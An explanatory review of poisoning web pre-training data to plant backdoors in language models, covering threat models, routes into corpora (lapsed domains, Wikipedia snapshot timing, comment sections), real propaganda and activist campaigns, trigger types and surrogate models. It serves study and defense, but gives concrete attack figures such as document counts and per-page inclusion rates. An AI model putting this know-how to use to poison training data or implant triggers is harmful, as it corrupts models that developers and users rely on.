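# Poisoning Pre-Training Data to Plant Backdoors in Language Models

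## Pre-training, data poisoning and backdoors

Most of the text that language models learn from comes from the open web, where anyone can publish. In a pre-training data poisoning attack, an outsider puts documents online, a developer's crawler collects them, and the model trained on them learns a behaviour the outsider chose. In most published attacks, that behaviour is a backdoor. The model works normally until a particular string or feature appears in its input, and then, for example, produces nonsense or runs a command on the user's computer.

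### Tokens, loss and the stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020, *You Autocomplete Me*). To write a sentence, the software around the model picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

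Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage of training. It adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, until the probabilities fit real text. For a document with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the quantity to push down is the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

which is small when the model gave high probability to the tokens that did come next. The training program takes a batch of documents, works out which way each parameter would have to move to lower the loss on that batch, moves them all slightly and goes on to the next batch.

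This formula does not distinguish true sentences from false ones, or an encyclopedia article from a page that an attacker posted last month. Suppose a few hundred documents contain the same odd string, always followed by the same passage. Making the passage probable after the string lowers the loss on those documents and barely affects the loss on the rest of the corpus, where the string hardly occurs. Ordinary training, working as intended, therefore favors parameters that encode the association. The number of documents needed has to be determined by experiment.

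Perplexity is the same loss on a friendlier scale, $e^{L}$ with natural logarithms. It is roughly the number of equally likely options the model was choosing among at each step:

- Four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 have a perplexity of $(1/64)^{-1/4} \approx 2.8$.
- Four random characters with a probability of 0.005 each have a perplexity of $1/0.005 = 200$.

This makes perplexity useful for detecting gibberish. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counted a reply as gibberish when its perplexity under a separate judge model exceeded 100, meaning the average token had a probability below 1%.

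Pre-training produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but awkward to use for anything else. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent (a model that acts through tools, for instance by typing commands). In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer continues next-token prediction on sample conversations that contain good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a second model that imitates human judgements, or a program that checks whether code or a command worked. These stages matter for poisoning because, as Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*,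 anything a model acquires in pre-training has to pass through them before it reaches a user.

### What is a backdoor and what is not

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, used "poisoning" for attacks that insert specially crafted points into the training data. Their attacker only wanted to make the model worse. A backdoor is narrower. The idea of planting one through a few poisoned training examples comes from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), who wanted certain inputs to get the attacker's answer while the model's performance on everything else stayed as it was. (Their paper is *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*.)

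Let $f$ be a language model, $x$ an ordinary prompt, $t$ the trigger (the string or feature that sets off the behaviour), and $B$ the set of outputs that count as the payload (the behaviour the attacker wants). The model has a backdoor if $P(f(x + t) \in B)$ is high while $P(f(x) \in B)$ stays about as low as in a model trained on clean data. Chen and colleagues gave 90% as an example of "high", though a far lower rate could still do damage. The second condition makes backdoors hard for a defender to detect, since a tester who does not know $t$ sees a normal model.

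A chatbot that answers properly until a code word appears, and then returns random characters, has a backdoor. This is the standard laboratory example. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) drew fresh random tokens for every poisoned document, so there was no fixed text for the model to memorise. The best the model can do after the trigger is to spread its probability thinly over the whole vocabulary, and sampling from that distribution produces nonsense.

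Poisoning can also work without a trigger. Zhang and colleagues trained a chatbot on invented dialogues in which the assistant always favoured one product of a pair, such as one brand of printer, so that every user who asked for a comparison would get the slanted answer. The boundary between attacks with and without a trigger is not always clear. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020) poisoned a model so that the phrase "Apple iPhone" led to negative text, and they called the phrase a trigger. To a user who asks about iPhones, the two attacks would feel much the same. The practical difference is probably how easily someone encounters the behaviour by accident, since people often compare printers but nobody accidentally types a string of ten rare punctuation marks.

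In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text reaches the model as input at run time. For example, an assistant might open a web page that contains a hidden instruction to send the user's emails to a stranger. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the name in *Not what you've signed up for*. The attack differs from poisoning because the model's parameters never change, and any model that follows the instruction is vulnerable. The two can be combined. In some of the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the trigger was a meaningless string, with no instruction in it, inside material that the agent read while doing a task. The harmful behaviour was already in the poisoned model, and models with clean pre-training data never produced the payload when they read the string.

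In the last case, someone tampers with the model rather than its data, by editing a model file before offering it for download. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, did this with BERT, a small language model that people adapt for tasks such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. After the user had fine-tuned the edited weights on clean data, a rare keyword still made the model label nearly every negative review as positive in most of their settings. But these attackers controlled the optimisation, so they could add a term to the loss that penalised any conflict between the backdoor and the user's later fine-tuning, which someone who can only publish text cannot do.

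Authors do not agree on these labels. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some papers use "poisoning" only for changes to the data, while others also use it for changes to the training procedure, called "model poisoning". *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, lists data poisoning, backdoor poisoning, model poisoning and indirect prompt injection separately. A headline about poisoning could refer to any of these. In November 2026, for example, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints could make coding agents run an attacker's code, but they were concerned with attacks that enter after pre-training.

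### What the attacker can do and does not know

Security researchers call their assumptions about an attacker a threat model. In the usual threat model for pre-training, the attacker can add documents with any content to the corpus, up to some budget, and can do nothing else. Zhang and colleagues mostly set the budget at 0.1% of the tokens, or a billion tokens for every trillion. A billion tokens is about 600,000 documents at 1,680 tokens each, the average length of the poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used. Whether a share of the tokens is the right unit for the budget is a separate question.

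The attacker does not know the model's architecture, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the rest of the data, or when the poisoned documents will appear in training. Hu and colleagues add to these unknowns the deployment details, such as the system prompt and the chat template, the markup that shows where the user's turn ends and the model's begins.

Poisoned documents land at random positions in the training data, so many may come early, with billions of clean tokens still to follow. An attacker who writes fake conversations also has to guess the chat template. Researchers who train their own victim models know all these details, so they have to act as if they didn't. Zhang and colleagues wrote their poisoned dialogues in the templates of five public models, none of which matched the template their victim models later learned. In their experiments with fake conversations,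 Hu and colleagues used 32 templates and left out the real one. Fendley and colleagues note that many data-poisoning papers are less strict and let the attacker know the victim's training procedure. This lets the attacker test the attack beforehand, but an outsider who targets a large commercial model can't run such a test on the model itself.

The threat model favors the attacker by assuming that the poisoned documents get into the corpus and survive whatever filtering the developer does. Results under this model show what happens if a given amount of poisoned text gets in, but they don't establish whether an attacker could get that much in, which needs separate evidence.

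### Poisoning the fine-tuning data instead

An attacker could also poison the post-training data. These datasets are far smaller, so a few poisoned examples make up a larger share of them, and the model trains on them last before release. Zhang and colleagues concede that access at this stage allows stronger attacks, but consider it less practical because companies curate their alignment data heavily and often check it by hand, while a pre-training corpus is too large for anyone to read. Souly and colleagues, however, point out that developers often buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though researchers have studied the feasibility of this less.

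Two studies of backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests suggest that the training stage matters. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on data in which harmful requests were normally refused but got a compliant answer when followed by a trigger. The backdoor took hold even when they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Zhang and colleagues tried to plant a backdoor of this kind through pre-training, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and it was the only one of their four attacks that did not measurably persist. They suspect that it needs more examples than the others because a base model also has to learn from the poison how to hold a conversation. The models and amounts of poison differed, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that a complicated behaviour is easier to plant in a model that can already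 chat.

In the best-known fine-tuning experiment, *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoors into language models and then gave the models clean safety training. The backdoors could survive this training, and did so more often in larger models. This is good evidence that safety training does not automatically remove a backdoor. The experiment does not show that poisoned web pages can produce a backdoored model, although people sometimes cite it as though it did.

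One reason is the amount of poisoned data. Zhang and colleagues object that the poisoning happened entirely after pre-training, on large amounts of malicious data, and that it is unclear what real attacker would have access between pre-training and safety training. A web attacker's documents are a tiny fraction of the pre-training corpus, and it is an open question whether the model would learn the backdoor from them.

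The other reason is that persistence seems to depend on how the backdoor was planted. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German in Pythia, an open research model with 6.9 billion parameters. They used several mixtures of poisoned and clean data, brought the attack to nearly 100% success each time, and then continued pre-training on clean text. The backdoors faded at speeds that varied with the mixture. They compared only three mixtures and drew no rule from them, but the differences are reason enough to be wary of applying a persistence result from concentrated fine-tuning to diluted pre-training. A backdoor from pre-training might be shallower and fade sooner, or it might be embedded in the model's general knowledge, which post-training hardly changes. Finding out requires pre-training a model on poisoned data and then post-training it.

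### Early history

Poisoning research began with small classifiers. Biggio and colleagues attacked support vector machines, which sort inputs into two classes, trained to tell handwritten digits apart. In their example runs, adding one crafted image to a training set of 100 raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. They assumed the attacker knew the whole training set, which they called generally unrealistic. Five years later, Chen and colleagues attacked a face-recognition system without knowing its model or training data. They added about 50 images to a training set of some 600,000, and the system then identified more than 90% of inputs carrying their trigger pattern as a person they had chosen. A pair of reading glasses could serve as a trigger in front of a real camera.

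Around 2020, researchers extended these attacks to language models that were small by today's standards. Schuster and colleagues got code-completion tools, one of them built on GPT-2, to recommend an insecure encryption mode. Wallace and colleagues produced their iPhone effect by fine-tuning a pre-trained language model on a poisoned set of about 50,000 Reddit comments. They used 150 poison examples that never mentioned the trigger phrase, and nearly 20% of the texts they then sampled about the iPhone were negative. As models grew, researchers kept targeting the later stages of training, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the cost of pre-training. In experiments that first appeared in 2024, Zhang and colleagues poisoned the pre-training data itself. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned text,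 then put all of them through SFT and DPO.

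## How poisoned text reaches a training corpus

Before a model can train on text that an attacker posts on the web, a crawler has to visit the page while the text is there. A program then extracts the readable text from the page's code, and the developer filters the result and selects what to train on. The attacker's text, like any other, can be lost at any of these steps. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, assembled a pool of 9.67 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), only 3.15 billion of them went into the final training mix.

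### Pages that change after someone has checked them

Hundreds of papers on poisoning had assumed that the attacker could alter the training data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do so.

One route is through datasets that contain only lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists links to images, each with a caption. Anyone training on it must download the images, perhaps years after the list was compiled. In the meantime, some of the domain names lapse, and whoever buys them can serve different images from the old addresses. In 2023, $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M. To see whether people still downloaded such datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and logged more than 800 downloads that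 they could have poisoned.

The remedy is to publish a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the file) with each address, so that the downloader can discard any file that has changed. Six of the ten datasets now include hashes. Harmless changes such as resizing also alter the hash, so this check discards usable images too. In one older dataset, only 1.1 million of the 2.9 million images still online matched the originals.

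Text corpora more often start from snapshots, which are copies that a curator makes at a particular time and then distributes. Everyone who downloads a snapshot gets the same text, so an attacker can't change it by buying a domain later. But any vandalism on a page when it is copied stays in the snapshot permanently. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but its snapshots went through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could time an edit to land just before the article was copied.

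Carlini and colleagues combined the accuracy of such predictions with 18 months of records on how fast editors reverted bad edits, and estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. Their estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves and expected that limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses would keep a real attacker below these figures.

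The 6.5% figure is the calculated fraction of malicious edits that would make it into the snapshot, though people usually quote it as a share of Wikipedia's articles. Poisoning 6.5% of all articles would require vandalizing more or less the whole encyclopedia, which the editors would surely notice. A 6.5% success rate per edit is more worrying, because about 3,850 edits would leave 250 poisoned articles in the snapshot, and Souly and colleagues found 250 documents sufficient for a simple backdoor.

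Carlini and colleagues proposed that Wikipedia either process articles in random order when making a snapshot, or delay each snapshot's release and apply moderators' corrections first. They calculated that a one-day delay would catch 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% for a five-minute delay. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the vulnerability.

### From 6.5% of Wikipedia to 0.27% of a corpus

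Zhang and colleagues used this estimate to argue that their budget of 0.1% of the training tokens was realistic. They took Wikipedia to be 4.3% of the training data of OLMo, an earlier model in the same family as Olmo 3, and multiplied:

$$0.065 \times 0.043 \approx 0.0028$$

They reported the result as "up to 0.27%" of the dataset, nearly three times what their attacks used.

The 4.3% appears to be a slip for 4.3 billion tokens. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024), which describes the corpus behind OLMo, reports that many tokens from Wikipedia and Wikibooks out of 3,059 billion, or 0.14%. *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) used a different tokenizer and reports 3.7 billion out of 2,668 billion, which is also 0.14%. Developers sometimes repeat Wikipedia many times in training, but that doesn't explain the gap here, because Groeneveld and colleagues trained on roughly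 one pass through a sample of the corpus. With the corrected share, the attacker gets about 0.009% of the tokens, about a thirtieth of what Zhang and colleagues estimated.

Wikipedia's share has also shrunk as corpora have grown. In Dolma 3 Mix, the corpus for Olmo 3, Wikipedia accounts for 0.04% of the tokens and Common Crawl for 76%, according to a breakdown in *SwaFlow* (2026).

| Training data | Wikipedia's share | 6.5% of that share | Source of the share |
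|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (2018) | over 75% | about 5% | Carlini and colleagues |
| The Pile (2020) | 1.5% | 0.1% | Carlini and colleagues |
| Dolma (2024) | 0.14% | 0.009% | Soldaini and colleagues |
| Dolma 3 Mix (2025) | 0.04% | 0.003% | *SwaFlow* |

An attacker who can poison only Wikipedia probably can't reach 0.1% of the tokens in a modern corpus. But Dolma contains 6.2 million encyclopedia articles, and 6.5% of them is about 400,000 documents, 1,600 times the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. How dangerous Wikipedia is as a route therefore depends heavily on whether the share of poisoned tokens or the number of poisoned documents determines if an attack works.

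### Comments on ordinary web pages

Most pre-training text comes from ordinary websites, and an attacker can write on many of those too, through the comment section. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment would end up in a training corpus. They split the probability into three factors:

$$P(\text{include}) = P(\text{injectable}) \times P(\text{captured} \mid \text{injectable}) \times P(\text{not filtered} \mid \text{captured, injectable})$$

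"Injectable" means that an outsider can put text on the page. "Captured" means that this text remains after a crawler saves the page and a program extracts its text. Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so multiplying them is valid even if, for example, pages with comments are worse than average and fail the filters more often.

For the first factor, Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4% of them. For the second, they took archived pages that had comments, replaced the comments with their own text (questions and answers averaging 37.5 words in total) and ran the extraction program used for Dolma 3. The inserted text survived extraction in 71.9% of cases.

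Then they applied Dolma 3's filters. Rules about length, repetition, odd symbols and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages, the English-language filter 40.4% of the remainder, and a classifier that scores quality 47.1% of what was left. Together that makes 5.5%. For 100,000 random pages, the losses look like this:

| Step | Pass rate | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages from the crawl | | 100,000 |
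| Page has comments | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

The inclusion probability is therefore about 0.13%. (In their introduction Graf and colleagues put it at 0.15%, without explaining the difference, which is small next to the other uncertainties.)

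An attacker who wants $n$ poisoned documents in the corpus has to try about $n/p$ pages, where $p$ is the inclusion probability. For 250 documents, this gives $250/0.0013 \approx 190{,}000$ pages. Only about 6,500 of those pages would have any comments, and the attempt ends immediately on the rest. A few thousand spam comments is a modest campaign, so if the estimate is anywhere near right, the volume of posting required will not protect developers.

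Graf and colleagues also point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's documents is more than all of Wikipedia, which makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. This comparison overstates the attack's reach because 0.13% is the chance of success for each page tried, so an attacker would have to try every page in Common Crawl to poison that share of it.

The wording of the comment seems to matter less than the page around it. The filters work on whole documents, and pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more than the 5.5% for poisoned pages. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise comments over several rounds with feedback from the pipeline, but survival did not rise significantly.

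Advertisements make the first factor large, since anyone can pay to have text appear on thousands of other people's sites, but the second factor, $P(\text{captured})$, is practically zero. Common Crawl saves a page's code as the server sends it and does not run the scripts in it, while an automated ad system fills the ad space only when a browser runs a script. Among more than a million ad units in Common Crawl's files, Graf and colleagues found that 93% were empty containers, and they found no text ads. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser so that the ads would appear. Three quarters of the ad units were now frames from another site, whose contents the browser hides from the surrounding page. About 6% contained readable text, but it was all either Google's own filler links or stray program code, not text from advertisers.

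### How far to trust the 0.13%

The estimate's first factor is probably too high, because a page that shows comments doesn't necessarily let strangers post them. In a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429, or 23%, took comments without an account. If these were the only usable pages, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03% and the number of pages to try would rise to some 800,000. This correction is rough because the two counts are hard to reconcile (the separate one has more pages with comments than the main sample has pages of any kind). An attacker could also create accounts where sites require them.

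The calculation also omits moderation. For ethical reasons, Graf and colleagues inserted text into archived copies of sites instead of posting on live ones, and they tested posting on their own local installations of blog software with default settings. Real sites have spam filters and owners who delete things, and a comment has to stay up until the crawler next visits, if it visits at all. Nobody has measured how much these obstacles lower the rate, but they could lower it a great deal for a campaign that posts near-identical text everywhere.

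The estimate could be higher or lower for other developers' pipelines. The language filter's figure is 40.4% because Dolma 3 keeps only English pages, and without that step the estimate would rise to roughly 0.3%. Removing comments before training would reduce it to nearly zero. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In a test by Graf and colleagues, this rewriting destroyed almost all gibberish payloads but left about two thirds of the claims that one brand was better than another.

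The largest laboratories do not disclose how they crawl and filter, so the figure for their models is unknown. Common Crawl is only a proxy for their crawlers. The sample excludes sites that already block Common Crawl, but different sites may block a laboratory's own crawler. The part of the web that crawlers can reach is also changing. Tori Noble wrote on Techdirt in June 2026 that website operators increasingly want to block bots that collect text for AI.

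Even if poisoned documents are included in the corpus, the attack may not work. Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents that were far longer than the comments here, which had fewer than 40 words and appeared on pages mostly about something else. It isn't obvious that 250 of these comments would have the same effect. Graf and colleagues trained models on their poisoned text, but they set the amount as a share of tokens, so their runs don't test whether 250 documents are enough.

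These points make 0.13% a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate for one open pipeline with little moderation. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, an attacker would need to post tens of thousands of comments, which spammers can manage.

### Attempts to influence training data

Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. They found one, whose new owner was showing advertisements, and no sign of an attack. Since then several groups, some of them openly, have tried to influence AI systems by publishing text, though what they intended is much better documented than what effect they had.

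Many chatbots search the web, and the effect of a false page found this way is easy to mistake for the effect of poisoned training data. When a user asks a question, the chatbot fetches pages and writes an answer from them, so a false page can change the answer on the day it is published. As with indirect prompt injection, the model itself does not change, and the effect ends when the page is taken down or the chatbot's operator blocks the site. An effect through training takes months to appear, and blocking the site afterwards does not undo it.

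In January 2026 activists launched Poison Fountain, a project that tries to get AI companies' crawlers to collect data meant to damage the companies' models. Futurism repeated a claim by a source of *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies. By August there was enough similar activity for TechRadar to publish a feature, *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. The activists state their intent openly, but it is unknown how much of the Poison Fountain material any developer has trained on or whether it did any harm.

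*Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) describes an activist campaign in which members of a Reddit group with 46,000 followers posted a joke story that Donald Trump had died of rabies on June 7, 2026. For some time, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo told users the story was true. The error probably came from live search rather than training, because the summary repeated a recent event with its date and the error seemed to be gone by the time of the article in August. The article nevertheless presents the episode as a success for data poisoning. Companies use the same route for marketing. *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reports that sellers of peptides spammed a Reddit forum for biohackers to influence ChatGPT and Google's AI search.

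The Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites, is a much larger operation. Ridl summarized a February 2025 investigation by the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation. The investigation found that the sites published about three million articles a year, nearly all copied from elsewhere, and had almost no readers. The investigators concluded that the sites were meant for AI training data. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the lack of readers, not from any statement or document from the network. A propaganda contractor might also publish millions of unread articles to justify its budget.

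In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. NewsGuard, as quoted by Meduza (2025), wrote of infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests live search, though many people took the report as evidence of poisoned training data. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of prompts and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually with a warning or as one side of a dispute.

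All 34 answers that cited Pravda came from prompts about obscure details rather than well-known falsehoods. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame "data voids", topics on which a search turns up few reliable pages. The study is fairly good evidence against a large effect on ordinary users, though its sample is small and entirely in English. It is weaker evidence about training, because a model that had absorbed a claim in pre-training could repeat it without citing anything, and the study mainly used citations to decide between the explanations. The two explanations are also compatible, since publishing three million articles a year can make Pravda the only source on an obscure topic.

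The closest look at training data itself is *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. DFRLab found 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The material has therefore been crawled, but DFRLab could not test whether it passed anyone's filters, because most of it is newer than the December 2023 knowledge cutoff of the model they used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

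They instead tried older propaganda, giving the base model the opening sentence of a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine. The model continued the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times in 2023. This is strong evidence that Meta trained on the text. It doesn't show that RT wrote the article to get it into training data, or that the finished chatbot would assert its claims in answer to an ordinary question.

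The same test failed for a site from another Russian campaign, Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab concluded that archived pages are not always used for training. That is true, but the failed test doesn't show that these pages were left out, because models reproduce only a small part of their training data and the pages may have been included without being memorized. The researchers had a clearer explanation for Glassbridge, a network of pro-Chinese sites. Many of its pages load their text with a script, so Common Crawl saved the pages without the text, just as it does with advertisements.

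DFRLab says the 40,000 Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" future models, citing the finding about 250 documents. That finding is a poor guide here because it concerns a trigger that occurs nowhere else in the corpus, whereas Pravda's articles about Ukraine are mixed with a huge amount of other writing on the subject. The network may have more influence on obscure subjects, or if it gets into sources that developers trust more. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents Wikipedia references that link to the network's sites. Counting Pravda pages in a finished corpus built from crawls made in 2025 or later would be a direct check, but outsiders can do this only where the developer publishes the data.

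## Kinds of trigger and why an attacker may need a surrogate model

The text an attacker adds to a corpus depends largely on the trigger. Some triggers require only a text editor, while others require a language model. The most useful model would be the victim model, but it has not been trained yet, so the attacker may need a surrogate.

### Four kinds of trigger

Rare strings are the simplest triggers. Researchers who attack text classifiers often use nonsense syllables such as "cf" and "mn". Their rarity keeps users from setting off the backdoor by accident, but the attacker then has to type the trigger or leave it somewhere the model will read it.

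An ordinary string is one that appears without the attacker's help. Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, give the example of a model that refuses every prompt containing "Current year: 2024", a line that software might well add to all its prompts. In some of the agent experiments by Hu and colleagues, the triggers were file paths containing a company's name. But ordinary strings also appear in clean text without the payload, so the poison probably has to outweigh those clean examples. A tester is also more likely to find the backdoor by accident.

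A trigger can also be a feature of the whole text, such as its grammar, style or topic. Fendley and colleagues call these "meta-triggers" and call fixed strings "concrete" triggers. They describe a trigger as a function $T$ that turns a clean input $x$ into a triggered input $T(x)$. With a concrete trigger, $T$ inserts, deletes or replaces particular characters. With a meta-trigger, $T$ rewrites $x$ until it meets some condition, such as following a certain grammatical template. Two inputs with the same meta-trigger may share no words. Fendley and colleagues add that nearly all published attacks insert or replace text, and that few researchers have studied deletion.

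Finally, some triggers never appear in the poisoned documents, as in the iPhone attack by Wallace and colleagues. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) used secret prompts of 256 random tokens, which the victim model first received during testing. This category overlaps with the others ("iPhone" is an ordinary string, and random tokens form a rare one), but it matters to the attacker because this kind of poison is by far the hardest to write.

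| Trigger | Example | What the poisoned documents contain | Model needed to write them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | "cf" | The string and the payload | None |
| Ordinary string | "Current year: 2024" | The string and the payload | None |
| Feature | A machine paraphrase | Text with the feature, and the payload | Usually one that can write such text |
| Absent from the data | 256 random tokens | Text that has a similar effect in training | Usually one the attacker can differentiate |

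### The case for a surrogate

The argument that a pre-training attacker needs a surrogate has four steps:

1. The victim model does not exist when the attacker writes the poison, because developers collect the data before they train on it.
2. The attacker therefore can't run the victim model to see its outputs. Nor can they differentiate it, which means computing how its loss would respond to small changes in its parameters or its input.
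3. Attackers can make some triggers and poisoned documents only by running or differentiating a model.
4. For these, the attacker has to use another model, the surrogate, and hope that the result carries over to the victim.

Step 1 is true of pre-training almost by definition. It is often false for fine-tuning, where the victim may start from a public model that the attacker can also download. Step 2 follows from step 1, although the attacker may be able to query the developer's previous model, which could resemble the next one. If that model is closed, the attacker sees its outputs but not its gradients.

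The argument is weak at step 3, which is true of only some attacks. To link a fixed string to a fixed payload, the attacker writes documents in which the payload follows the string. Ordinary training then teaches the victim model the link, whatever its architecture. Zhang and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor without a surrogate, and it persisted through post-training at a poisoning rate of only 0.001%.

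An attack is weaker when the poisoned examples leave out the trigger. Wallace and colleagues tested this on a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, with a training set of about 67,000 examples. When fifty poisoned examples contained the trigger phrase, the model classified every negative test review with that phrase as positive, for all three phrases they tried. When the fifty examples shared no token with the trigger, the success rate for a James Bond title was 49%. Leaving out the trigger does make the poison harder to find, because a defender who notices that the model labels negative reviews of one film as positive can't find the cause by searching the training data for the film's title.

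Even a hidden payload does not strictly require gradients. In the revised version of *Winter Soldier*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) cite hand-made methods that scatter overlapping fragments of a sequence across documents. Some documents contain A followed by B, others contain B followed by C, and the model learns the sequence A, B, C. They say their own gradient-based poison works at poisoning rates several orders of magnitude lower. If so, the advantage of using a surrogate model is that the attack needs much less poison.

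An attacker with a simple trigger can still benefit from using a surrogate model for trial runs. Muhamed and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on sets of poisoned examples drawn from the same pool. Within each of three settings, they kept the trigger, the payload, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples fixed, yet the success rate ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples they picked. There are about $10^{21}$ ways to choose 9 examples from 900, which is too many to try. They therefore fine-tuned on a few hundred sets and trained a small model to predict success from a set's text. They then used this model to rank millions of untried sets and tested only the most promising.

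This method beat the best alternatives that score each example separately, by an average of 30 percentage points, probably because examples can duplicate or complement each other. The predictor also remained useful when it was trained on small fine-tuning runs and applied to full-scale ones. But all these experiments used fine-tuning. In pre-training, each trial would mean pre-training another model, and the random choice of examples should matter less with hundreds of poisoned documents than with a handful. The result is a good reason to doubt any test that uses a single random set of poisoned examples, but it doesn't show that a pre-training attacker needs trial runs.

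Depending on the attack's design, an attacker may still need a model to write text or to supply gradients. The model requirements for these two jobs are very different.

### Models that write the trigger

If the trigger is that a text has been paraphrased, the attacker must rewrite each input separately. This can be done by hand for a few examples, but thousands require a machine. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, used ChatGPT to reword reviews and news items without changing their meaning. They relabeled the reworded texts with their target label and fine-tuned a classifier on a mixture of reworded and original texts. The rewording added no particular word or phrase that could serve as the trigger, so the classifier had to learn subtle statistical differences between human text and ChatGPT's.

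With BERT as the victim, the attack succeeded on an average of 97% of triggered inputs across five datasets, and accuracy on clean inputs fell by about 2 points. The paraphrases were also far more fluent than the text produced by earlier feature triggers. Their perplexity was about 38, compared with roughly 148 for sentences forced into a fixed grammatical template and 142 for text machine-translated into another language and back.

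The subtle paraphrase trigger was less reliable on short texts. On a dataset of sentences averaging 19 tokens, its success rate fell from 90% to 56% after three further passes of fine-tuning on clean data, while backdoors with rare words as triggers stayed at 100%. The paraphrase trigger held up much better on longer product and restaurant reviews, at 93% and 97%, presumably because a longer text contains more evidence of who wrote it.

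ChatGPT is a surrogate here only in a loose sense, because it did not have to resemble BERT, a much smaller model with a different design. A model that only writes the trigger needs to write well and consistently, and the attacker does not have to guess anything about the victim's parameters.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) later automated more of the process in *AutoBackdoor*. Their agent proposed a natural trigger phrase for a given topic, wrote the poisoned examples, and checked each one before keeping, revising or discarding it. One of the resulting backdoors made a model recommend McDonald's when a question mentioned "fast food". They fine-tuned three open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and between 10 and 200 poisoned ones. On Llama 3.1, the success rate was 61% with 10 poisoned examples and 96% with 200.

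The agent's triggers were harder to notice than crude ones. GPT-4, acting as a judge, detected only 5–8% of the prompts containing them, but nearly all the prompts with crude triggers. They were not stronger, since a fixed string at the start of the prompt did slightly better with 200 examples, at 99%. A person could also have thought of an ordinary string like "fast food", so the agent mainly adds speed and variety.

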